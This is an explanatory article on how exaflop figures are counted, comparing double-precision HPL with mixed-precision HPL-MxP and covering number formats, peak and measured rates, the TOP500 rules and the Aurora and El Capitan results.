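# Double-precision LINPACK, mixed-precision benchmarks and the counting of exaflops

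## What is an exaflop, and why does the number format matter?

An exaflop is a computing speed of 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) arithmetic operations per second. Supercomputer centres use the term for their largest machines, and companies use it for the clusters of chips that train AI models. The term does not specify the kind of operation. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, reaches 1.809 exaflop/s on one standard test and 16.7 exaflop/s on another. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the June announcement of a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, gives both figures. The top ten were unchanged in the November list (TOP500, 2026).

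Both figures are correct. The smaller one comes from HPL (High-Performance LINPACK), which solves a huge set of linear equations entirely in 64-bit arithmetic. The larger one comes from HPL-MxP, which solves the same kind of problem to the same accuracy but does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers. Shorter numbers make such a difference because of how computers store numbers and how chips multiply them.

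### Operations, speeds and totals

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication (less often a subtraction or division) on numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. Chips often do two at once, multiplying a pair of numbers and adding the product to a running total. WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of processors, and the US Commerce Department's *Technical Note on "Adjusted Peak Performance"* both count this multiply-add as two operations. The convention matters because matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of multiply-adds. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ of them, or about 2n³ operations.

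Each prefix is a thousand times larger than the one before: a teraflop/s is 10¹² floating-point operations per second, a petaflop/s 10¹⁵, an exaflop/s 10¹⁸ and a zettaflop/s 10²¹. Chip makers quote integer performance in TOPS (tera-operations per second) because integer arithmetic has no floating point, though some writers loosely call these operations flops too.

Some people use "FLOPs" for a speed, in operations per second, and others use it for a quantity, the total number of operations in a whole job. The training compute of an AI model is a quantity. El Capitan, running for a day at its HPL speed, would do about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The size of a figure often shows which meaning is intended. For example, "10²⁵ FLOPs" has to be a total, because as a speed it would be ten million exaflop/s.

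The term "exaflop" does not specify how many bits each number has. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* define flop/s as 64-bit additions or multiplications, and for decades people in scientific computing could assume that definition. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* shows how that assumption can now mislead. China planned to add about 100 exaflops of capacity by 2025. At El Capitan's price of roughly $600 million for two exaflops, that would have cost $30 billion, which HPCwire found absurd; more likely, the plan counted operations on shorter numbers. In *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) hope that the field will stop quoting flop/s without the number format, because a 4-bit operation is so different from a 64-bit one.

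### How a computer stores a number

A floating-point number has three fields: a sign, an exponent and a significand. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, gives the rule for reading them:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand

Pi, for instance, is about 1.5708 × 2¹. The sign bit is 0, the exponent field encodes the 1 in 2¹, and the significand field holds the part after the point, .5708, in binary. The leading 1 is always there, so the hardware does not store it. More exponent bits widen the range between the largest and smallest numbers, and more significand bits give more digits.

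The IEEE 754 standard defines FP64 (double precision), FP32 and FP16. Google designed BF16 for neural networks. It has the same exponent as FP32 but a shorter significand. Nvidia's TF32 takes up 32 bits in memory but uses only 19 in arithmetic. FP8 has two main versions, E4M3 (in the table below) and E5M2, named after their numbers of exponent and significand (or "mantissa") bits. E5M2 has one fewer significand bit but a wider range. INT8 stores whole numbers.

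| Format | Bits | Exponent / significand bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Largest value | Pi becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 11 / 52 | 16 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 3.141592653589793 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 / 23 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.1415927 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 / 10 | 3 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 / 10 | 3 | 65,504 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 / 7 | 2 to 3 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 / 3 | 1 | 448 | 3.25 |
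| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 / 1 | under 1 | 6 | 3 |
| INT8 | 8 | none / 7 | 2 | 127 | 3 |

BF16 approximates pi as closely as FP16 only by coincidence. Between 2 and 4, FP16 values are 1/512 apart and BF16 values are 1/64 apart, but one of the BF16 values is close to pi.

FP4 has only seven positive values (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so it needs a scale factor to be useful, and INT8 benefits from one too. As Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *INT v.s. FP*, current formats divide the data into blocks of 16 or 32 numbers and store one scale factor for each block. If the largest number in a block is 10, INT8 stores 10 as 127 and pi as 40. The 40 converts back to 3.1496, which is much closer to pi than the 3 in the table.

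### Why short numbers are fast

A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication on paper, pairing every bit of one significand with every bit of the other, so n-bit significands need a grid of about n × n cells. Counting the hidden leading 1, WikiChip gets 24² = 576 cells for FP32, 11² = 121 for FP16 and 8² = 64 for BF16. The same calculation gives 53² = 2,809 for FP64, while *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) notes that an FP8 multiplier needs only a 4 × 4 grid. In *BFloat16*, Wang and Kanwar (2019) report similar results from Google's chip design, where a BF16 multiplier takes about half the silicon of an FP16 one and an eighth of an FP32 one. Integer multipliers follow the same rule, and the cost model in *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) multiplies the two bit widths.

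The square rule covers only the multiplier. A working unit also has to handle exponents, round, and add up the products, usually in a longer format than the inputs, so finished chips gain less than the rule predicts. AMD (2025) gives peak matrix rates for the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, of 122.6 teraflop/s in FP64, 980.6 in FP16 and 1,961.2 in FP8. FP16 is therefore 8 times as fast as FP64, and FP8 is 16 times as fast, compared with about 23 and 176 times under the square rule. The gains presumably also depend on how much silicon AMD gave each format.

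Halving the bits in each number also halves the memory a program needs and doubles how many numbers arrive per second, as *A differentiable software suite for accelerated simulation of turbulent flows* (2026) points out. This can matter more than faster arithmetic. A slide from the chip conference Hot Chips (2019) gives the energy of one access to main memory as 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, orders of magnitude more than the operation that uses the data. The MI300A can read at most 5.3 terabytes per second, or about 0.66 trillion FP64 numbers. To keep its FP64 matrix circuits busy, it must use each number it fetches about 185 times. Programs that use each number only once or twice are limited by memory speed, so a shorter format helps them mostly by reducing the data they move.

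### Who needs the digits

Every operation rounds its result, and a simulation feeds each result into the next step, perhaps billions of times. Subtracting nearly equal numbers makes the relative error worse. With three digits, 3.14 − 3.13 leaves 0.01, which has only one digit of information, and programs that model air or heat subtract neighbouring values all the time. Carson explains that the usual guarantees of accuracy for solving n equations hold only if n times the rounding error of a single operation is below 1. In FP64 that error is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the condition is almost always met. In 16-bit arithmetic the guarantee fails at around 10,000 equations, which is a small problem for an exascale machine. These are worst-case bounds, and Carson notes that a probabilistic analysis can replace n with its square root.

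So FP64 is partly a necessity and partly a safety margin. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) says scientists treat it as the standard because it makes robust, accurate results relatively easy to get, and Agullo and colleagues observe that programmers who use it usually don't have to think about rounding. Many simulations start from measurements accurate to only a few digits. Carson argues that parts of these simulations can safely use shorter number formats, provided someone has checked that rounding errors stay smaller than the errors already present.

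Neural networks need less precision and can usually do their task equally well with approximate values. Wang and Kanwar mention models that became more accurate at lower precision, an effect that researchers usually attribute to regularization (roughly, a little noise stops a model from fitting its training data too closely). In Google's experience, networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent, which sets a format's range, than to that of the significand, so BF16 keeps all eight of FP32's exponent bits. Google's chips use BF16 only for the multiplications and add up the products in FP32. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) warns that chips designed around neural networks' tolerance for low precision pose problems for simulation and financial modelling.

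### Matrix units, dense rates and sparse rates

Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, so chip makers build circuits for that one job. A matrix unit multiplies small blocks of numbers at once; Nvidia calls its version a tensor core. The matrix unit in Google's second- and third-generation chips is a grid of 128 × 128 multiply-add cells. Numbers pass from cell to cell, so each is used in many products after a single fetch. AMD's matrix circuits double the FP64 rate of its ordinary circuits, but their largest gains are in low precision. Slides from AMD (2024) on the MI300X, a sister chip of the MI300A, list 256 FP64 matrix operations per clock tick in each compute unit, against 2,048 in FP16 and 4,096 in FP8.

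Those rates are dense rates, meaning that the chip does every multiplication. Many chips also have a sparse rate, usually twice as high, which relies on a method that Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues at Nvidia introduced in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021). In every group of four consecutive values in one of the two matrices, at least two must be zero. The chip keeps only two values from each group, with a 2-bit index for each one's position, and multiplies them by the matching entries of the other matrix. This skips half the multiplications, but the advertised rate still includes them. On Nvidia's A100, the FP16 rate is 312 teraflop/s dense and 624 teraflop/s sparse.

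To create the zeros, Mishra and colleagues trained each network normally, set the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero, and then repeated the training to recover the lost accuracy. Only large multiplications came close to doubling in speed. Sparsity is even harder to use during training. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that one stage of training needs the weight matrix transposed, and the zeros are then no longer in the pattern the hardware requires. A sparse rate therefore applies mostly to running finished models that have been pruned to that pattern. Sparse rates are also easily quoted without the label, as in Carson's table of formats on Nvidia's H100 chip, which lists the sparse figure of 1,979 teraflop/s for FP16 without identifying it as sparse.

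### Peak and measured speed

All the chip rates above are theoretical peaks, calculated from hardware specifications. The MI300A has 228 compute units, each performing up to 256 operations per cycle, and a top clock speed of 2.1 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these gives 122.6 trillion operations per second, the FP64 matrix figure on the data sheet. A slide in Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes such a peak as "the fastest a machine can run without software or data." TOP500 calls it a "paper computation", an upper bound that no program will exceed.

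A measured speed comes from a real run, in which processors wait for memory and for each other. The TOP500 list gives both the speed measured with HPL, called Rmax, and the theoretical peak, called Rpeak. LineShine, the Chinese machine now in first place, measured 2.198 exaflop/s in FP64 against a peak of 2.736, or about 80 percent. That ratio is flattering because solving dense linear equations is very regular work. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* states that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance.

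The amount of hardware needed for an exaflop depends on which rate is counted. On paper, one exaflop/s takes 8,157 MI300A chips in FP64 matrix arithmetic, 510 in dense FP8 and 255 in sparse FP8.

Interpreting an exaflop figure therefore requires knowing its number format, whether it was measured or is a calculated peak, whether the rate is dense or sparse, and what task the machine was doing. El Capitan's 1.809 exaflop/s is a measured, dense FP64 rate for solving linear equations. Its 16.7 exaflop/s is also measured and dense, for the same kind of task, but most of the operations were in low precision. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025) write in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* that rates like this one are "not the traditional flop/s".

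## How does the TOP500 measure a double-precision exaflop?

The traditional flop/s figure comes from the LINPACK benchmark, which began as an appendix to the 1979 users' guide for LINPACK, a library of routines for solving linear equations. The appendix listed how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. The fastest machine that year, a Cray 1, performed 3.4 million operations per second. The table of results kept growing, "more as a hobby than anything else", according to TOP500, which has used the benchmark to rank computers since 1993.

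Anyone running the original LINPACK test could not change the code, even the comments. In the version used for the TOP500, operators choose how many equations to solve and may write their own solver if it follows certain rules. Many start from *HPL* (2018), by Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, a free program that spreads one problem over a whole machine.

### Solving the equations

HPL fills an n × n matrix A and a list b of n numbers with random values, then solves Ax = b for the n unknowns x. The system is dense, meaning practically every equation involves every unknown.

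HPL uses the elimination method that students learn for two or three equations. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown. It repeats this with the second equation and the second unknown, and so on, until the last equation has only one unknown. The remaining coefficients form a triangular matrix U, and the multipliers form another triangular matrix L. Multiplying L by U gives back A, apart from some reordering of its rows, so the method is called LU factorization. That leaves two easy systems to solve, Ly = b from the top down and then Ux = y from the bottom up, finding one unknown at a time. According to Netlib's *HPL Algorithm*, HPL solves the first system during elimination by attaching b to the matrix as an extra column, which elimination turns into y.

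Elimination can go badly wrong when it divides by a small number. Take these two equations:

0.0001x + y = 1
x + y = 2

The solution is x ≈ 1.0001 and y ≈ 0.9999. A computer that keeps only three digits removes x from the second equation by subtracting 10,000 times the first. The exact result is −9,999y = −9,998, but both numbers round to −10,000, which erases the second equation's own coefficients and gives y = 1. Putting that into the first equation leaves 0.0001x = 0, so x = 0.

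Partial pivoting prevents this by first swapping rows so that the computer divides by the largest available number in the column. With x + y = 2 on top, the computer subtracts 0.0001 times that equation from the other and gets 0.9999y = 0.9998. This rounds to y = 1, and then x = 2 − 1 = 1. Both values are correct to three digits.

HPL makes this search in every column. The search takes very little time on a single processor, but on an exascale machine each column is spread across many nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Finding the largest number takes a round of messages, and swapping two rows moves data across the network. The TOP500 uses random matrices so that nobody can skip this work.

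### Checking the answer

Elimination overwrites the matrix, so after solving the system HPL generates the same random numbers again and computes how far Ax is from b. An HPL log on GitHub from 2019 gives the formula for the check:

‖Ax − b‖ / (ε × (‖x‖ × ‖A‖ + ‖b‖) × n) < 16

The double bars mean the largest absolute value in a list of numbers, or the largest sum of absolute values in any row of a matrix. The symbol ε is the rounding error of one FP64 operation, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The fraction therefore compares the error left in the equations with the error that rounding could reasonably cause. Netlib's description gives a threshold "of the order of 1.0", but the program uses 16.

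The check also works on the small example. In three-digit arithmetic, ε = 0.005, so the denominator is 0.005 × (1 × 2 + 2) × 2 = 0.04. The wrong answer, x = 0 and y = 1, misses the second equation by 1, so it scores 25 and fails. The answer with pivoting misses the first equation by 0.0001, so it scores 0.0025 and passes.

### Counting the operations

HPL does not tally what the chips do. It credits every run with the same number of operations for a given n:

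(2/3)n³ + (3/2)n²

The first term comes from elimination. When m equations remain, removing one unknown changes about m × m coefficients. Each change takes a multiplication and a subtraction, so the step takes about 2m² operations. Adding these up as m falls from n to 1 gives roughly (2/3)n³. The second term covers smaller steps such as the triangular solves. HPL divides the total number of operations by the time taken to solve the system. In the GitHub log, solving 5,040 equations took 9.86 seconds, or 8.66 billion operations per second.

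An exascale machine needs a far bigger problem. With n = 20 million, the matrix has 400 trillion entries of 8 bytes each and fills 3.2 petabytes of memory. The run counts as about 5.3 × 10²¹ operations, which would take about 89 minutes at 1 exaflop/s. The n² term accounts for less than a thousandth of a second of that time.

Operators have good reason to make n as large as they can. Doubling n quadruples the data but multiplies the arithmetic by eight, so the processors do more work on each number they fetch and spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. TOP500 advises filling about 80 percent of memory. A problem too big to fit slows the machine down, because it has to keep moving data in and out of memory.

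The list's data include both n and the measured speed, and Lockwood points out that you can calculate any listed run's duration from these. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, solved 28,773,888 equations at 1.012 exaflop/s, so its run must have lasted about 4 hours and 22 minutes. Its matrix took up 6.6 petabytes.

### The rules

Because the operation count is fixed in advance, an algorithm that did less work could raise a machine's score. TOP500 therefore fixes the method as well. The algorithm "must conform to LU factorization with partial pivoting", and its operation count "must be 2/3 n^3 + O(n^2) double precision floating point operations". The O(n²) stands for smaller terms that grow no faster than n².

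This excludes, for example, Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations. It splits each matrix into four blocks and combines them with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. A machine that used it would still get credit for all eight. Using it once could inflate a score by up to about 14 percent, and applying it repeatedly would add more. TOP500 adds that the errors can be 10 to 100 times larger than with ordinary multiplication.

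The other exclusions concern precision. Operators may not solve the system in lower precision and then refine the answer, as HPL-MxP allows, and they may not emulate floating-point arithmetic with integers. TOP500 needs these explicit rules because the residual check alone cannot enforce 64-bit arithmetic. The check's tolerance grows with n, so for 20 million equations a relative error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ would pass. That is far above the rounding error of FP64, and a refined low-precision solution can easily be that accurate. TOP500 judges precision by the number of bits in the arithmetic, whatever the manufacturer calls it, so the 64-bit "single precision" of Cray's old vector computers qualified.

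The rules let entrants choose much of the setup, including the problem size, the software and how the machine divides up the work, so a score depends on how well people tune the run as well as on the hardware. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, scored 1.102 exaflop/s in 2022 and now scores 1.353, with less than 4 percent more cores. Most of that gain must have come from better software, different settings or higher clock speeds.

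### Rmax, Rpeak and the current list

Five systems have a measured speed (Rmax) of at least one exaflop/s. The figures below, including the theoretical peaks (Rpeak), come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), and all five are unchanged in the November list.

| System | Location | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Rmax ÷ Rpeak | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% | 42.2 |
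| El Capitan | Livermore, US | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% | 29.7 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% | 24.6 |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% | 38.7 |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% | 15.8 |

A ranking by Rpeak would put El Capitan first. LineShine leads because it turns more of its peak into measured speed.

The ratio is an unreliable grade for a machine because Rpeak is a less uniform figure than Rmax. TOP500 calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock speed and warns that some processors run faster than that. LineShine's listed peak is exactly the product of its 13,789,440 cores, 1.55 billion cycles per second and 128 operations per cycle. Each of El Capitan's MI300A chips has 24 ordinary processor cores and 228 compute units. If the list counts all of these as cores, the machine has 45,000 chips and its Rpeak works out at about 63 teraflop/s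 per chip, roughly half of the 122.6 that AMD gives for FP64 matrix arithmetic. Apparently the listed peak leaves out the extra speed of the matrix units. Including it would raise Rpeak to about 5.5 exaflop/s and lower the ratio from 64 to 33 percent, without changing what the machine can do.

Another reason for Aurora's low ratio is that Rpeak seems to cover the whole machine, while Rmax comes from a run on 87 percent of its nodes. The run used 9,234 nodes, but the core count on the list divides evenly by 10,624, the number of nodes in the full machine. For the nodes used in the run, the ratio would be about 59 percent.

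### How Aurora reached an exaflop

Aurora first appeared with a partial result in November 2023, when 5,439 nodes reached 0.585 exaflop/s. In May 2024 it reached 1.012 exaflop/s on 9,234 nodes. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from Intel and Argonne achieved these results.

Each node has two conventional processors (CPUs), six graphics processors (GPUs) and eight network cards. For the exascale run, HPL divided the matrix into blocks of 384 × 384 numbers and distributed them among 55,404 processes, one per GPU, arranged in a grid of 162 by 342. It then processed the matrix in 74,932 rounds, each averaging about a fifth of a second. In each round, the CPUs factorized a strip 384 columns wide, exchanged the rows that pivoting required and sent the strip to the other processes. The GPUs then updated the rest of the matrix with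 one large matrix multiplication.

As the run goes on, the remaining matrix gets smaller. The multiplication shrinks with the square of the remaining size, but the messages shrink only in proportion to it. Goto and colleagues timed the phases and found that multiplication took most of the time early in the run, but row exchanges later overtook it and the machine slowed down. The slowdown has a limited effect on the score because HPL has done seven-eighths of the arithmetic by the halfway round. The team chose the shape of the process grid to keep multiplication dominant for as long as possible.

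Most of the other changes dealt with data movement. The engineers tied each process to a GPU, memory and network card on the same side of the node, so that data travelled a shorter distance. They copied data between CPUs and GPUs while the GPUs were calculating. On each CPU, one network card handled the row exchanges and the other three handled the broadcasts, so the two kinds of traffic didn't delay each other.

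Operations in which many processes wait for one another were also a problem, because at this scale a brief fault on one network link could hold up a whole column of the grid. The engineers replaced the most sensitive of these operations with direct messages between pairs of processes and saw fewer stalls afterwards. They also tested the machine for slow nodes and unstable links before long runs, because a single failure could end a run that had been going for hours.

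It is hard to say how much each change helped, because time on the full machine was scarce and the team could not rerun the benchmark with one setting altered at a time. Goto and colleagues grade their own evidence, and among these choices only the shape of the grid is supported by measurements. The evidence for the others comes from what the engineers noticed during runs or from reasoning about the hardware.

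Between the two campaigns, Aurora's score rose 73 percent while the number of nodes rose 70 percent, so speed per node rose only about 2 percent, from 107.6 to 109.6 teraflop/s. A node running alone reached 139 teraflop/s. The large increase in score came from using more of the machine, and the engineering kept the added nodes from slowing each other down. Argonne has not submitted a new full-system HPL result since 2024 because it now gives that computing time to scientific projects.

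### How "exascale" came to mean FP64

The official American definitions of exascale mention neither HPL nor 64-bit numbers. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines exascale computing in terms of a machine that performs "near or above 10 to the 18th power operations per second". The Exascale Computing Project, the Department of Energy programme that prepared for these machines, likewise refers to a billion billion operations per second without naming a number format. Its stated goal was a gain in application performance rather than a flop rate. In a fact sheet, the Exascale Computing Project (2018) promised 50 times more computing power for real applications than systems such as Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer, could deliver.

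"Exaflop" took on its 64-bit meaning because people used LINPACK to decide when a machine had passed a milestone. The Department of Energy says its ASCI Red supercomputer opened the terascale era in 1996 with a "peak performance" of 1.34 teraflop/s, but that figure is the LINPACK result. TOP500's historical table lists ASCI Red's measured speed as 1.338 teraflop/s and its theoretical peak as 1.830.

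The same thing happened with exascale in May 2022, when TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) named Frontier "the first true exascale machine" based on its HPL result of 1.102 exaflop/s. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) also reported two higher figures for Frontier, 6.86 exaflop/s on HPL-AI, as HPL-MxP was then called, and a theoretical peak of 1.6 exaflop/s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022) put the peak at 2 exaflop/s, but gave the same HPL result as TOP500, to within rounding.

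"First" here means first on the list. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that China by many accounts already had two exascale systems, one of which had been running for more than a year. No results had been submitted for either, so TOP500 did not rank them. No Chinese machine led the list between 2017 and LineShine's debut in June 2026. Sun Yat-sen University's announcement of that result, *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), did specify that it was in 64-bit double precision.

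## Why does HPL-MxP report several times more exaflops on the same machine?

HPL-MxP lets operators solve the equations in low precision and then refine the answer, which the TOP500 rules forbid. Elimination accounts for almost all the arithmetic in HPL, and matrix units do it many times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. The 16-bit solution has about three correct digits at best, so a short second stage in FP64 uses iterative refinement to bring it up to the accuracy of an HPL solution.

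### Correcting a rough answer

To see how refinement works, suppose a computer has to solve 3x = 1 but has only a rough value, 0.33, for the inverse of 3. Multiplying the right-hand side by 0.33 gives a first guess of x = 0.33. Since 3 × 0.33 = 0.99, the guess leaves a shortfall of 0.01, called the residual. The computer then solves 3d = 0.01 with the same rough inverse, gets d = 0.0033, and adds this correction to the guess.

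| Pass | Guess | Residual (1 − 3x) | Correction (0.33 × residual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 |
| 2 | 0.333333 | 0.000001 | 0.00000033 |

Each pass multiplies the error by 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01, which adds two correct digits, so seven passes would reach 16 digits. The rough inverse stays the same throughout, and its accuracy determines how fast the error shrinks. A rough inverse of 0.3 would shrink the error only tenfold per pass, and 0.7 would make it grow by 10 percent per pass.

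Only the rough inverse can have low precision, because a computer that kept two digits throughout would round 0.3333 back to 0.33 and make no progress.

For a system of equations Ax = b, the low-precision factors L and U replace the rough inverse. The computer finds the residual r = b − Ax in FP64, solves LUd = r for the correction d, and adds d to x. For the previous section's equations, 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, elimination with pivoting in three-digit arithmetic gave x = 1 and y = 1, which satisfies the second equation but overshoots the first by 0.0001. Solving for the correction with the same three-digit factors gives +0.0001 for x and −0.0001 for y. The new answer, x = 1.0001 and y = 0.9999, is correct to about eight digits.

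Refinement is cheap because the computer factorizes the matrix only once. Each pass takes about 2n² operations to compute Ax and another 2n² to solve the two triangular systems. For 10 million equations that makes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, about 1.7 million times fewer than the factorization. (Emulated FP64 is a different technique, in which groups of low-precision operations reproduce FP64 results during the calculation itself.)

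### From Wilkinson to GMRES

The British mathematician James Wilkinson analysed refinement in the 1960s as a way to add digits to a solution that was already sound. Dongarra and Luszczek recount that in 2006 Julie Langou and colleagues used it instead to save time, doing the factorization in 32-bit arithmetic and then recovering the lost digits through refinement. On most computers of the time this could at best double the speed, since FP32 ran about twice as fast as FP64.

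The method works only if the low-precision factors are accurate enough, which depends on the matrix. A matrix's condition number is the largest factor by which a small relative change in the equations can grow in the solution. As a rule of thumb, each pass of plain refinement multiplies the error by the condition number times the rounding error of the low-precision format. FP32 has a rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so plain refinement works for condition numbers up to roughly 17 million. FP16 has a rounding error of about 0.0005, which lowers the limit to about 2,000. Above the limit, further passes either don't improve the answer or make it worse.

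Erin Carson and Nicholas Higham addressed this in 2017 by replacing plain refinement with GMRES, the generalized minimal residual method, which Saad and Schultz had published in 1986. Plain refinement adds each correction just as it comes. GMRES keeps all the corrections it has found and looks for the best mixture of them. It starts like plain refinement, solving LUd₁ = r for a first direction d₁. It then multiplies A by d₁ and solves with L and U again to get a second direction d₂, and so on. After k steps it chooses the weights c₁ to cₖ in

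x = x₀ + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ

that leave the smallest residual, measured after solving with L and U.

In the one-number example, the first correction of 0.0033 was 1 percent too small. GMRES would compute that 3 × 0.0033 makes up only 0.0099 of the missing 0.01, scale the correction up to match, and get exactly one third. With millions of unknowns, no single scale factor is right for all of them, so GMRES has to combine corrections in several directions.

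L and U act here as a preconditioner, an approximate inverse of A that makes the system easier for GMRES to solve. If the factors are good, multiplying A by this approximate inverse gives a matrix close to the identity, just as 0.33 × 3 = 0.99 is close to 1. The method works with considerably less accurate factors than plain refinement needs, and Dongarra and Luszczek note that Carson and Higham designed it for badly conditioned matrices. In 2018, Carson and Higham extended the analysis to three precisions in one calculation, and Azzam Haidar and colleagues used Nvidia's tensor cores for the FP16 part.

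The benchmark launched in 2019 as HPL-AI. In 2020 Shuhei Kudo and colleagues ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with no GPUs, and reached 1 exaflop/s. Fugaku's HPL score was slightly above 0.4 exaflop/s. The HPL-AI result was one of the first measured at that scale, about two years before Frontier passed 1 exaflop/s in FP64.

### A run from start to finish

HPL-MxP's *Rules* and Dongarra and Luszczek describe essentially the same procedure:

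1. The program generates a random matrix A and a list b. Unlike HPL, it builds the matrix so that elimination works without pivoting.
2. It may rescale the numbers to fit the narrow range of a short format.
3. It factorizes the matrix into L and U in low precision and uses them to compute a first solution.
4. It improves that solution with GMRES (the rules also permit other iterative methods), working in FP64 with L and U as the preconditioner.
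5. It undoes any scaling and puts the final solution through HPL's error test, with the same threshold.

The factorization can use more than one format. In the example that both sources give, the program factorizes each narrow strip of columns in 32-bit arithmetic, then updates the rest of the matrix by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding up the products in 32 bits. Adding them up in 16 bits could lose small terms. In FP16, neighbouring values just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and a running total of ones would never exceed 2,048. Most of the arithmetic is in the matrix update, which is also the part that suits matrix units.

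If GMRES has not converged after 50 iterations, the run is invalid. Dongarra and Luszczek say that a handful is usually enough, and they present the limit as a balance between the quality of the factors and the speed of refinement. An operator who sacrificed too much accuracy in the factorization would exceed the limit.

The benchmark's designers supply a reference program as a starting point. Chip makers and supercomputer centres write their own optimized versions, and the rules call for a detailed explanation of the algorithm they used.

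### What the score counts

HPL-MxP calculates its score by dividing the same operation count as HPL by the total time for scaling, factorization and refinement. The GMRES refinement adds to the time but not to the operation count. The final error test is not timed, so its speed does not affect the score.

The score is therefore an FP64-equivalent rate, the speed at which a computer would have to carry out ordinary FP64 elimination to solve a system of that size in the same time. For example, TOP500 lists an HPL run in which CHIE-4, a Japanese cluster with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (SoftBank, 2025), solved 9,795,584 equations at 135.4 petaflop/s. That works out at about 77 minutes. At its HPL-MxP speed of 3.3 exaflop/s, CHIE-4 would solve a system of the same size in a little over three minutes.

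The score is also close to the number of operations the machine performs each second, because elimination takes about (2/3)n³ operations in any format. El Capitan did carry out roughly 16.7 billion billion operations per second, but at much lower precision than in its HPL run.

Refinement hardly affects the result on a large machine, because the work of factorization grows with n³ and that of each refinement pass with n². Ten passes add 6 percent to the arithmetic for 1,000 equations but only 0.0006 percent for 10 million. The operation count somewhat understates the time refinement takes, because GMRES uses each matrix entry only once or twice per pass and is therefore limited by memory speed. Dongarra and Luszczek also warn that this phase can be relatively long because all processors have to wait for each other at certain points.

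By a rough estimate, El Capitan's chips, running at full memory speed, could together read the 3.2-petabyte matrix of a 20-million-equation problem in about 13 milliseconds. Ten passes over the matrix would take a few tenths of a second for memory access, plus the time for messages between nodes, while the factorization would take more than five minutes. For this reason, Lockwood describes HPL-MxP as essentially a measurement of tensor-core speed at whatever precision the operator picks.

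### An easier matrix

Part of the gain over HPL comes from skipping pivoting rather than from lower-precision arithmetic. HPL-MxP can skip pivoting because of how it builds its matrices. On Aurora, the row exchanges that pivoting requires slowed the later part of the HPL run. Lockwood counts avoiding this communication as one way HPL-MxP is easier than HPL.

An earlier version of the benchmark's rules required a diagonally dominant matrix. The generator fills the matrix with random numbers, then sets each diagonal entry to the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row. The diagonal entry is then far larger than anything else in its column, so the program can safely divide by it without searching the column for a larger entry.

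A diagonal that large makes the problem almost trivial. In a system of 10 million equations with random off-diagonal coefficients between −1 and 1, each diagonal entry is about 5 million. The other coefficients in the row have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so together they contribute less than 2,000 times a typical unknown. Ignoring them and dividing each number in b by its diagonal entry gives the unknowns to about three digits, without elimination. Repeating this on the residual would add another three digits each time. About five passes would solve the system in around 10¹⁵ operations, whereas the benchmark score is calculated as if it took 6.7 × 10²⁰.

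The rules prevent this shortcut by requiring an LU factorization with the usual operation count. Dongarra and Luszczek still object to matrices whose diagonal grows in proportion to n, which they consider suitable for debugging and tuning but not for official results. Such matrices make the solution predictable and make poor use of the short formats. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the multipliers in L in the example would be around 10⁻⁷, so many would become zero or keep only one digit.

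They recommend a much smaller diagonal, based on an experiment with random matrices of up to 46,340 equations. They ran ordinary FP64 elimination with pivoting and recorded the largest number it divided by. This number grew roughly in proportion to √n and was mostly between five-eighths of √n and √n. For 10 million equations, √n is about 3,200, rather than 5 million. A diagonal of that size should give the program divisors about as large as those pivoting would have found. The diagonal could be even smaller, but the program would then need more refinement.

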